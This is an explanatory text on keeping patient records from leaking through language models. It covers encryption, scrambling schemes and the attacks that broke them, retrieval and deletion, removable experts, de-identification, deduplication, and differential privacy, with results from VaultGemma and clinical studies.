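If Anna withdraws, the hospital destroys her key. Nobody can then calculate her code from her name, as long as no copy of the key or list of names and codes survives. The hospital needs a separate key for each patient, because destroying a shared one would cut the link between name and code for everyone. Outsiders could never connect her name to P7F3, so destroying the key mainly protects her from hospital staff and from anyone who might have stolen the key later.

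Replacing the harpist's name doesn't protect her from someone who knows that the orchestra has only one harpist. That person can prompt the model with her age and job and may get her diagnosis back. The appointment details that exposed patients in the family-practice experiment might also work without the name. The hospital could change "harpist" to "musician" and shift the dates, but some details that identify a patient, such as age, also help a model to make a diagnosis. A rare disease can identify someone by itself. Replacing names doesn't anonymize a genome, because the sequence itself identifies the person.

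The hospital can give Anna, the harpist, a new code in future training data, but the old weights would still connect her with tuberculosis.

### Encrypting the medical words as well

Sheth, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models*, also encrypt the medical content. Their system, HERALD, runs on the hospital's computers. It picks out names, medical terms and other informative nouns and numbers, reduces each to its dictionary form, encrypts it with a secret key and puts markers around the result. Anna's note might become:

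> [K2], [V0], [M7] in the [B3]. Seen on [R9] with a [H4] and [W6]. Diagnosis: [T5].

Tuberculosis is encrypted as T5 in every patient's note, so a model can learn that H4 and W6 often accompany T5 without being given the words these codes replace. The hospital decrypts the model's answers itself.

Sheth and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the best accuracy under each form of encryption. Guessing would give 25%.

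| What the software encrypts | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% |
| Sensitive words in the question | 68.3% |
| Sensitive words in the question and the answer options | 57.7% |
| The whole question | 53.8% |
| The whole question and all the options | 39.4% |

Encrypting only the sensitive words in the question lowered performance by about eight percentage points. In a hospital, though, the answer is often sensitive too. If Anna's training record ends with a readable "tuberculosis", the model can memorize it. The third row, where performance fell by 19 points, is therefore closer to the protection she needs. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.45 to 0.92 for text classifiers trained on obfuscated text, compared with 0.64 to 0.94 for the original text.

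HERALD changed what the models reproduced. Given a long readable prefix, a model trained on plain text exactly completed 64.6% of its training questions and 40.2% of questions it had never seen. A model trained on encrypted text completed 22.5% and 12.4%, and its output often had codes in place of sensitive words. Sheth and colleagues attribute the matches to ordinary text completion, but the plain-text model completed more of its training questions than unseen ones, which suggests that it had memorized some of them.

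The codes don't always hide the facts. In an example from the paper, a reader could guess the encrypted word in "The patient's HIV test came back positive" from the rest of the sentence. An attacker can also use how often a code appears, since the most frequent diagnosis code in a heart clinic's notes probably stands for a common heart condition. An attacker who works out a code can then read it in any patient's notes.

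In cancelable biometrics, each person can have their own key, but HERALD needs one key for all patients, because a model can't learn about tuberculosis if the word has a different code in every file. The hospital therefore can't cancel Anna's key alone. If it destroys the shared key, it can no longer read the model's coded answers. If it switches to a new key, it must retrain the model on the new codes. A thief who has already copied the old key can still decrypt the old codes. Sheth and colleagues recommend changing keys regularly but leave key management outside the scope of their study.

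### Training on scrambled data

Other researchers tried to scramble whole records while keeping them useful for training. The best-known attempt, *InstaHide* (2020), blends each private image with another private image and several public ones, then flips the signs of the pixels at random:

$$e = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_k p_{k-2})$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the private images, $p_1$ to $p_{k-2}$ are the public ones, and the $\lambda$ values are random proportions that add up to 1. The mask $\sigma$ is a random list of plus and minus signs, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result looks like noise to a person, but a neural network can still learn from it.

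Carlini and colleagues broke the scheme within months. They dropped the signs, which undid the flipping because 0.3 and −0.3 both become 0.3. They then trained a network to recognize when two encodings shared a private image, used it to group the encodings, and calculated the image that best fit each group. This worked because the scheme encodes each image many times with different partners, whose effects largely average out. InstaHide's designers had published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge, and the attack recovered close copies of all 100.

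Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that small random changes to the images before encoding could defeat this attack, but they also broke the strengthened version. Cancelable biometrics has a similar weakness, since a thief can learn more about a finger by combining several templates made from it. Patients also have nothing to revoke with InstaHide, and once the encodings are public, anyone can keep them and wait for a better attack.

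Scrambling has worked better when only the values to be predicted are secret. *Decoy* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants an outside company to predict demand for heart care from public air-quality data. The hospital encodes its admission figures, the company trains a model to predict the encoded figures, and the hospital decodes the predictions.

Older encodings also leaked in this setting. Segalini and colleagues tested random projection, the same kind of transformation as in the fingerprint example. The strongest pattern in the encoded figures still followed the difference between busy and quiet periods. An attacker who knew only the range of possible values could use this pattern to reconstruct the figures with 33% less error than by always guessing the middle of the range. Adding random noise protected the figures far less. Training averaged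 the noise away, and the attacker's error was 95% lower than with the midpoint guess.

Decoy first reshapes the figures so that they spread out almost equally in every direction. If $v$ is a reshaped list of figures and $Q$ is a secret rotation, the company receives

$$Z = \frac{Qv}{\|Qv\|}$$

Dividing $Qv$ by its length $\|Qv\|$ leaves only its direction. Evenly spread data looks the same after any rotation, so the company can't tell which rotation the hospital used. With two of the four versions of Decoy, no attack based on the range alone beat guessing the midpoint on any of the four datasets. Prediction accuracy ranged from slightly better than with unprotected figures to moderately worse.

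Every record shares the same rotation, so the protection can disappear if original figures leak together with their encodings. On one dataset, when two time series leaked, the attacker's error was about 85% of the error from guessing the midpoint. When 128 of the dataset's 416 series leaked, it fell to about 2%. The hospital could choose a new rotation and pay for new training, but the company would still have the old encodings. Decoy also leaves the model's inputs readable, so it can't hide notes that a model has to read.

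Its guarantee concerns the average size of the attacker's errors. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) warns that this measure can miss leaks of meaningful information. For example, a reconstructed X-ray might be wrong in most of its pixels and still show a tumor.

### Keeping records outside the weights

A hospital can avoid these problems by never training on its patients' notes. In retrieval-augmented generation, the notes stay in a database, which a program searches for each question. Suppose a doctor asks how Anna's tuberculosis was treated. The program converts the question into an embedding, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, checks that the doctor may read them and adds them to the prompt. The model generates its answer from those passages, and its weights don't change.

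A thief would learn nothing about Anna from the weights but would get her full file by copying the database, a risk hospitals already have to guard against. The main drawback is that the model can learn less. It can look up one patient's treatment, but it can't pick up a pattern spread over 30,000 files because it reads only a few passages at a time.

Deleting a note from the database takes seconds. Finding everything that other programs have made from it takes longer. Xu and colleagues warn that search indexes, caches and the memories of AI agents can keep deleted information or bring it back after an update. To remove Anna, the hospital would have to:

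1. Delete her notes and every passage cut from them, then search other patients' files for mentions of her, such as her brother's family history.
2. Delete the embeddings of those passages from the search index, since an attacker may be able to turn embeddings back into the original data, as experiments with DNA have shown.
3. Clear stored answers about her and any summaries that an AI agent has saved.
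4. Remove her from the logs, where each recorded prompt may include the notes that the program retrieved.
5. Make her records in the backups unreadable, or keep a list of deletions to repeat whenever someone restores a backup.
6. Check whether anyone has trained a model on the logs or notes.
7. Ask the system about her, both immediately and after later updates.

If the hospital finds such a model in the sixth step, her diagnosis may be in its weights, and the remaining options are retraining or unlearning. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when a model keeps learning from new data, because each version depends on the ones before it. The hospital also can't check copies held by outside companies, and Xu and colleagues note that a company's confirmation of a deletion doesn't verify it.

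Destroying encryption keys works well for backups, which are hard to edit. A hospital can encrypt each patient's records with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. Destroying a patient's key then makes every encrypted copy of that patient's records unreadable at once, including copies already stolen. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) applies this method, called cryptographic erasure, to the memory of AI agents. The method fails if someone has copied the key or saved the text unencrypted.

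The same method can't remove Anna's data from a model's weights. A backup can stay encrypted until somebody needs it, but the hospital has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and no part of them holds only her data.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) presents an image classifier, MUNKEY, that gives every training image its own entry in an external memory and learns the entries along with the weights. To unlearn an image, the developer deletes its entry. This is almost instant and requires only the image's identification number, so a hospital could do it after deleting the image. But the shared weights were also trained on that image, and deleting the entry doesn't change them. The method therefore works only to the extent that training kept each image's details in its own entry, which the developer has to test.

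### Removable modules

A hospital that wants to train a model on its records can confine what the model learns from them to a separate module. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way. They trained a seven-billion-parameter public model on web text, then made a copy for each data source. In each copy, they froze the public weights and trained only an added module, or expert. Because every expert learned to work alongside the same public model, the researchers could combine the experts afterward without pooling the data.

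At each layer of the combined model, a router scores the experts for every token and blends the outputs of the best few:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top}k(r(x))} \text{softmax}(r(x)_i)\, M_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input for the token, $M_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, $r(x)_i$ is that expert's score, and $k$ is the number of experts in use. Softmax turns the scores into proportions. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. To withdraw a hospital's data, the developer deletes the hospital's expert and that expert's row.

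Shi and colleagues state that this removes the data completely. That follows from the design if the developer only combines the experts, because the hospital's data has then influenced no other part of the model. An optional last step weakens the guarantee by tuning all the router's rows together on public documents, which each owner selects for their similarity to its private data. The hospital's selection can therefore affect the other owners' rows. A developer who needs a strict guarantee can repeat the tuning without the hospital's documents or skip it. Skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

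The public model alone averaged 42.4 over the same 31 tasks. The two averages imply that adding the seven experts improved the score by 24%, though Shi and colleagues describe the gain as 41%. In a smaller test with three added experts, the combined model scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. Removing the news expert made the combined model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. None of the data came from patients.

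Removing an expert deletes everything it learned, which is a problem if only one patient wants to leave. If the family practices had trained one expert on all their patients, they would have to drop 26,948 people or retrain the expert without Anna. Dividing the patients into shards, as in SISA, would reduce the retraining.

Giving each patient a separate expert isn't practical. FlexOlmo's experts have about four billion parameters each, so 26,948 of them would need more than 100 trillion. Adapters, the small add-ons that developers train on top of frozen weights, take far less space, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that uses them for opt-outs. But an adapter trained on Anna's 14 notes would mostly memorize details about her. A module has to be trained on many patients' notes to learn about tuberculosis in general, so deleting it can't remove just one patient. Even deleting a whole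 biobank's module may not be enough to withdraw a person's genetic data, since a relative's DNA could be in another module.

Removing an expert also doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded, and an expert can leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues tested for leakage with 10,000 mathematical documents, giving each model the first 32 tokens of a document and sampling ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The public model, which had never seen the documents, produced 0.1% of them, the combined model 0.7%, and a model trained on the mathematical data alone 1.6%. Shi and colleagues consider this acceptable for some owners, but they advise anyone with private or sensitive data to train their expert with differential privacy before sharing it.

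## Limiting what a model can memorize during training

A module that a hospital can remove later may still leak patients' records while in use. The hospital can lower that risk by deleting identifying details or repeated text before training, or by limiting how much any one record can change the weights.

### Removing identifiers

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes two ways to de-identify records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital can follow the Safe Harbor rule and remove 18 kinds of information, including names, dates and record numbers, or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is minimal. HIPAA doesn't regulate de-identified data, so the hospital can share it more easily.

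Software usually does the removal. Some tools search for patterns, such as the layout of a phone number, or for names on a list. Others are trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers, but may not work well on another hospital's notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained tool that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Pattern matching can also flag too much. On web text, only about 30% of the strings that Subramani and colleagues' detectors flagged as phone numbers were phone numbers. In a medical note, such a mistake could delete a test result.

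*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools for finding identifiers in 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Stanford's TiDE found 75.9% of the 5,322 identifiers that annotators had marked, though it ran without the list of patients' details that it normally uses. The best language model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% but still missed about two identifiers per note. Many of these were local, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Listing categories of local identifiers in the instructions cut these local misses from 61 to 13.

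The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were real identifiers. A hospital that measures its software against human annotations may therefore overestimate the share of identifiers the software catches.

### What de-identified notes still reveal

Even perfect removal of identifiers leaves clues in the rest of the note. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) de-identified 222,949 notes from a New York hospital system with a standard tool. They then trained a small language model to guess the patient's sex, borough, local income level and type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. The AUROC for borough was 0.59 from the diagnosis alone, 0.78 from the de-identified note and 0.83 from the original note.

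They used these guesses to search a list of patients and picked one of the matches at random. At best, this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the 0.0091% success rate of always guessing the most common value of each fact.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that Safe Harbor allows, because the de-identified notes predicted the borough almost as well as the originals. But an original note also contains the patient's name, which is far more identifying than a borough. The 0.34% success rate depends on the size of the list. The attack covered about 17,000 patients, and the six facts allow 5,760 combinations, so an average combination would fit only about three patients. In a list of everyone in New York, far more people would fit each combination, and the list wouldn't contain the dates of hospital notes. The experiment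 shows that de-identified notes contain identifying clues, but its success rate doesn't apply to the general public. An attacker who knows more about the patient could succeed more often.

Removing identifiers before training should still make extraction harder. In the family-practice experiment, leakage rose sharply when the prompt included a name, date of birth and visit date, all of which Safe Harbor requires removing. Ronaghi and colleagues leave tests on de-identified notes to future work. A model trained on such notes could still memorize the diagnosis and any details left in the note.

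### Removing repeated text

Because models memorize repeated text so readily, developers often deduplicate their training data. One method deletes any run of at least 50 tokens that appears elsewhere in the data. Another splits each document into short overlapping pieces and measures how many pieces two documents share:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two sets of pieces. The top of the fraction is the number of pieces found in both documents, and the bottom is the number of different pieces found in either. If the result is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.8, the developer keeps only one of the documents.

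The measured benefit of deduplication varies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), either deduplication method cut memorized output to about a tenth. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that deduplication helped with sequences that appeared up to about 100 times, but not with more frequent ones, perhaps because the filter missed some near-copies. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports only a slight reduction for the Pythia models. Their developers trained them on the deduplicated data for one and a half passes, which may have offset some of the benefit.

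Near-copies are a serious weakness of deduplication. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted ten copies of each of 100 test sequences, each about 100 tokens long, in books and fine-tuned a model on them. A membership inference attack scored 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 with four tokens changed in each copy, compared with 0.59 for a sequence planted only once. Spacing those four changes evenly was enough to evade a filter that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row.

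Hospital notes contain many copies of both kinds because doctors copy text from earlier notes into new ones. In 500 hospital admissions examined in *CARE* (2026), 19.9% of sentences repeated earlier content from the same admission, and 16.5% were exact repeats. A filter with a 50-token minimum would miss a short sentence copied by itself. A hospital could instead compare individual sentences within each patient's file. This might reduce ten copies of the line about Anna Berg's tuberculosis to one, but it would miss a doctor's reworded account of the same illness.

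Deduplication is worth doing, since *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that duplicates account for most memorization in heavily duplicated datasets. But deduplication doesn't limit what a model can memorize from the remaining copy, especially over several training passes.

### How differential privacy sets a limit

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, so nobody has to decide in advance which details are sensitive. It uses the same kind of inequality as certified unlearning, but compares training with and without any one record. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $T$ of possible models,

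$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, training is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to produce a model that reveals Anna's tuberculosis when her record is included as when it is left out.

The same factor limits membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the training data, seeing the model can raise that chance to at most 88%, or odds of 7.4 to 1.

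The $\delta$ has to be very small. A program that printed each record with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition, even with $\varepsilon = 0$. If $\delta$ were 0.00001, such a program would print about four of the 378,035 family-practice notes on average. Developers therefore aim for a $\delta$ well below one divided by the number of records.

The limit applies to the finished weights and to anything people do with them afterward. An attacker can sample thousands of answers, round the weights or fine-tune the model on other data without exceeding the limit. This is a major advantage over approximate unlearning, where a new test may always reveal something that earlier tests missed. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that protecting the weights is a poor fit for services that release only outputs. A hospital that publishes its model, however, does need to protect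 the weights.

### Training with clipping and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes the ordinary training step so that no record can move the weights very far. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) sets out the procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of about $b$ records and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on that record.
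2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $c$:

$$\bar{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise and divide by $b$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_i \bar{g}_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 c^2 I)$$

4. Update the weights, using a step size $\eta$: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\tilde{g}$.
5. Add the privacy used in this step to a running total, and stop training before the total exceeds the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

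Suppose Anna's unusual record gives the gradient $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. With $c = 1$, clipping shrinks it to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Without clipping, a record's influence would have no limit, so no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

For each weight, the noise $z$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma c$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. This standard deviation is the same for small and large batches, so larger batches have less noise per record. With $\sigma = 0.61$, the noise per record is about $0.0012c$ in a batch of 500 but only $0.0000012c$ in a batch of 500,000. Hospitals are therefore at a disadvantage because their datasets are small.

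In the last step, a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total $\varepsilon$. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that accountants track how the privacy loss is distributed over the whole run, which gives a tighter total than adding up the $\varepsilon$ of every step, since simple addition overstates it. Random batches also help, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used Anna's record.

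### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD from the start. The developers' report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same 13-trillion-token collection as an earlier model, Gemma 2, in batches that averaged about 518,000 sequences.

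Training with privacy protections made the model less capable. The table compares it with a newer Google model of about the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

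Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap in the factual accuracy of longer answers. On science topics, VaultGemma's accuracy averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

To test VaultGemma for memorization, Google drew about a million samples evenly from its sources of training text. It gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and compared the next 50 tokens the model generated with the original text. VaultGemma reproduced none of the samples, even when the test allowed small differences. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization.

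In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi reassessed this result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They pointed out that a random sample consists mostly of text that appears only once, which models rarely memorize. They instead chose 14,460 sequences that appear at least five times in the Pile and again gave the model the first 50 tokens. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and 12.7% if up to a tenth of the tokens could differ. With five attempts per sequence, the exact rate rose to 9.8%.

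Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9% exactly in one attempt, so VaultGemma's rate was about 30% lower. How much of this difference comes from differential privacy is hard to say, because Gemma 2 2B also has about twice as many parameters and larger models memorize more. Diwan and colleagues couldn't see VaultGemma's training data either. But coincidental matches of 50 tokens are rare, and one of the completed texts was the second half of a cryptographic hash, which can't be predicted from the first half.

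They also prompted the model 200 times for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers contained details that they could confirm online, such as a council employee's name and employer. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorization.

The 7.6% is consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee because the guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record. Google's test was a fair check on text that appears once, but it would have missed most memorization of repeated text. A hospital that tests a uniform sample of notes could similarly miss the patients whose details appear most often.

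### When one patient has several records

The guarantee that matters to Anna is the one for all her records together. Suppose she appears in four sequences and the guarantee covers one sequence with $\varepsilon = 2$. Removing her sequences one at a time applies the inequality four times, and each application multiplies the probability by up to $e^2$. In general, if $D_k$ is the dataset without her $k$ sequences,

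$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k) \in T] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

For four sequences, her $\varepsilon$ is 8 and the factor rises from about 7.4 to about 2,981. The $\delta$ also becomes about 466 times larger. Using VaultGemma's values, the bounds are:

| Sequences with her data | Total $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Total $\delta$ |
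|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 |
| 4 | 8 | 2,981 | 0.00000005 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 |
| 14 | 28 | 1.4 trillion | Above 1 |

With four sequences, an attacker who started with even odds that her data was in the training set could end up with odds of 2,981 to 1. With 14, the bound rules out nothing, because it allows any probability up to 1. These are worst cases, and the actual leakage may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer proves it.

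Such numbers are realistic. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times. The family-practice patients each had about 37,000 tokens of notes, enough to fill 36 sequences.

A hospital can avoid this by making the patient the protected unit. It groups all of Anna's notes, computes one gradient for the group and clips that gradient. This requires knowing which notes are hers, and the Munich hospital data of Szep and colleagues had no such grouping. Grouping also leaves fewer units to spread the noise across, which lowers accuracy. Even then, a mention of Anna in her brother's file would count as part of his data.

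Developers often choose a narrower unit. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses one X-ray image as the unit, so a patient with four images has a weaker guarantee than the stated $\varepsilon$.

### Relatives' genomes

Relatives cause the same problem even if a biobank protects each person as a unit. Suppose Anna and her three children all contribute their DNA, and the guarantee for each person is $\varepsilon = 2$. The limit on what the model can reveal through all four genomes is $\varepsilon = 8$, the same as for four notes about one patient. Even if Anna never took part, her children's records can still expose variants they inherited from her, within a combined limit of $\varepsilon = 6$.

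The biobank could treat each family as one unit, but it may not know who is related, and families have no clear boundary. If the unit stops at siblings, cousins' records can still reveal shared variants. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Nour Almadhoun, Erman Ayday and Özgür Ulusoy that studies this weakness in simpler statistics than trained models. It covers attacks on differentially private query results from genomic datasets with dependent records.

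### What private training costs in medicine

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to intensive-care discharge summaries. Without differential privacy, the F1 score was 0.52. With differential privacy, the best scores were 0.26 at $\varepsilon = 2$, 0.29 at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 0.33 at $\varepsilon = 6$.

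At the two looser settings, distillation worked best. The researchers trained two larger models with differential privacy, one to write artificial summaries and one to code them, then trained the small model on their output. The small model was never trained on real records, so their privacy guarantee also covered it. Artificial summaries alone gave an F1 of only about 0.22. *SynBench* (2025) reports a similar loss for another clinical classifier. The classifier scored 67.6 on original text, 61.4 on artificial text made without differential privacy, and 22 to 26 on artificial text made with it, so most of the loss came from the privacy protection.

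Membership inference against Dufour and Duncan's private models scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than chance. But the attack scored only 0.57 against the model without differential privacy, so there was little leakage to detect. A few patients can also be highly exposed without changing the average much.

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on German hospital records, using differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 6$. Privacy lowered the model's average score for writing follow-up plans only from 0.719 to 0.701, but it lowered the F1 for extracting facts from pathology reports from 0.862 to 0.551. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.289 on extraction, so privacy removed more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. The pathology dataset had only 2,553 reports, about a tenth the size of the other dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

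Private training also had an uneven effect on name leakage. It reduced the small model's correct completions from an average of 46 to 27 when the prompt included the first letter of the name. But without that hint, a model with eight billion parameters made 13 correct greedy completions after private training, up from 8 after ordinary fine-tuning and the same number as before any fine-tuning. Those 13 were probably guesses, which differential privacy isn't meant to prevent.

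There is less evidence on accuracy for genomic data. Belfiore and colleagues trained their generators of artificial mutation profiles with $\varepsilon = 1$, which generally made membership inference less successful. Their small model matched the mix of mutation types in real data best when trained privately, but none of their models reproduced the original statistics well. They used one chromosome from 2,504 people, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a large genomic model would lose under private training.

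### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about a person that a model can infer from other people's records. If an insurer knows that Anna smokes, it can still use a model trained with differential privacy to predict that she has a higher risk of lung cancer. A genomic model trained this way can still infer a missing *APOE* variant from the DNA around it.

The guarantee also covers only the training run. It doesn't protect notes that a thief copies from the hospital's database, embeddings that the hospital sends to a partner, or passages that a retrieval program adds to a prompt. VaultGemma's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is outside the guarantee too, because Google built it without differential privacy.

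Private fine-tuning likewise protects only the fine-tuning data. The *VaultGemma* report points out that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model memorized during pretraining. If Anna's diagnosis was in the pretraining data, a model that a hospital fine-tuned with a very small $\varepsilon$ could still reveal it to users.
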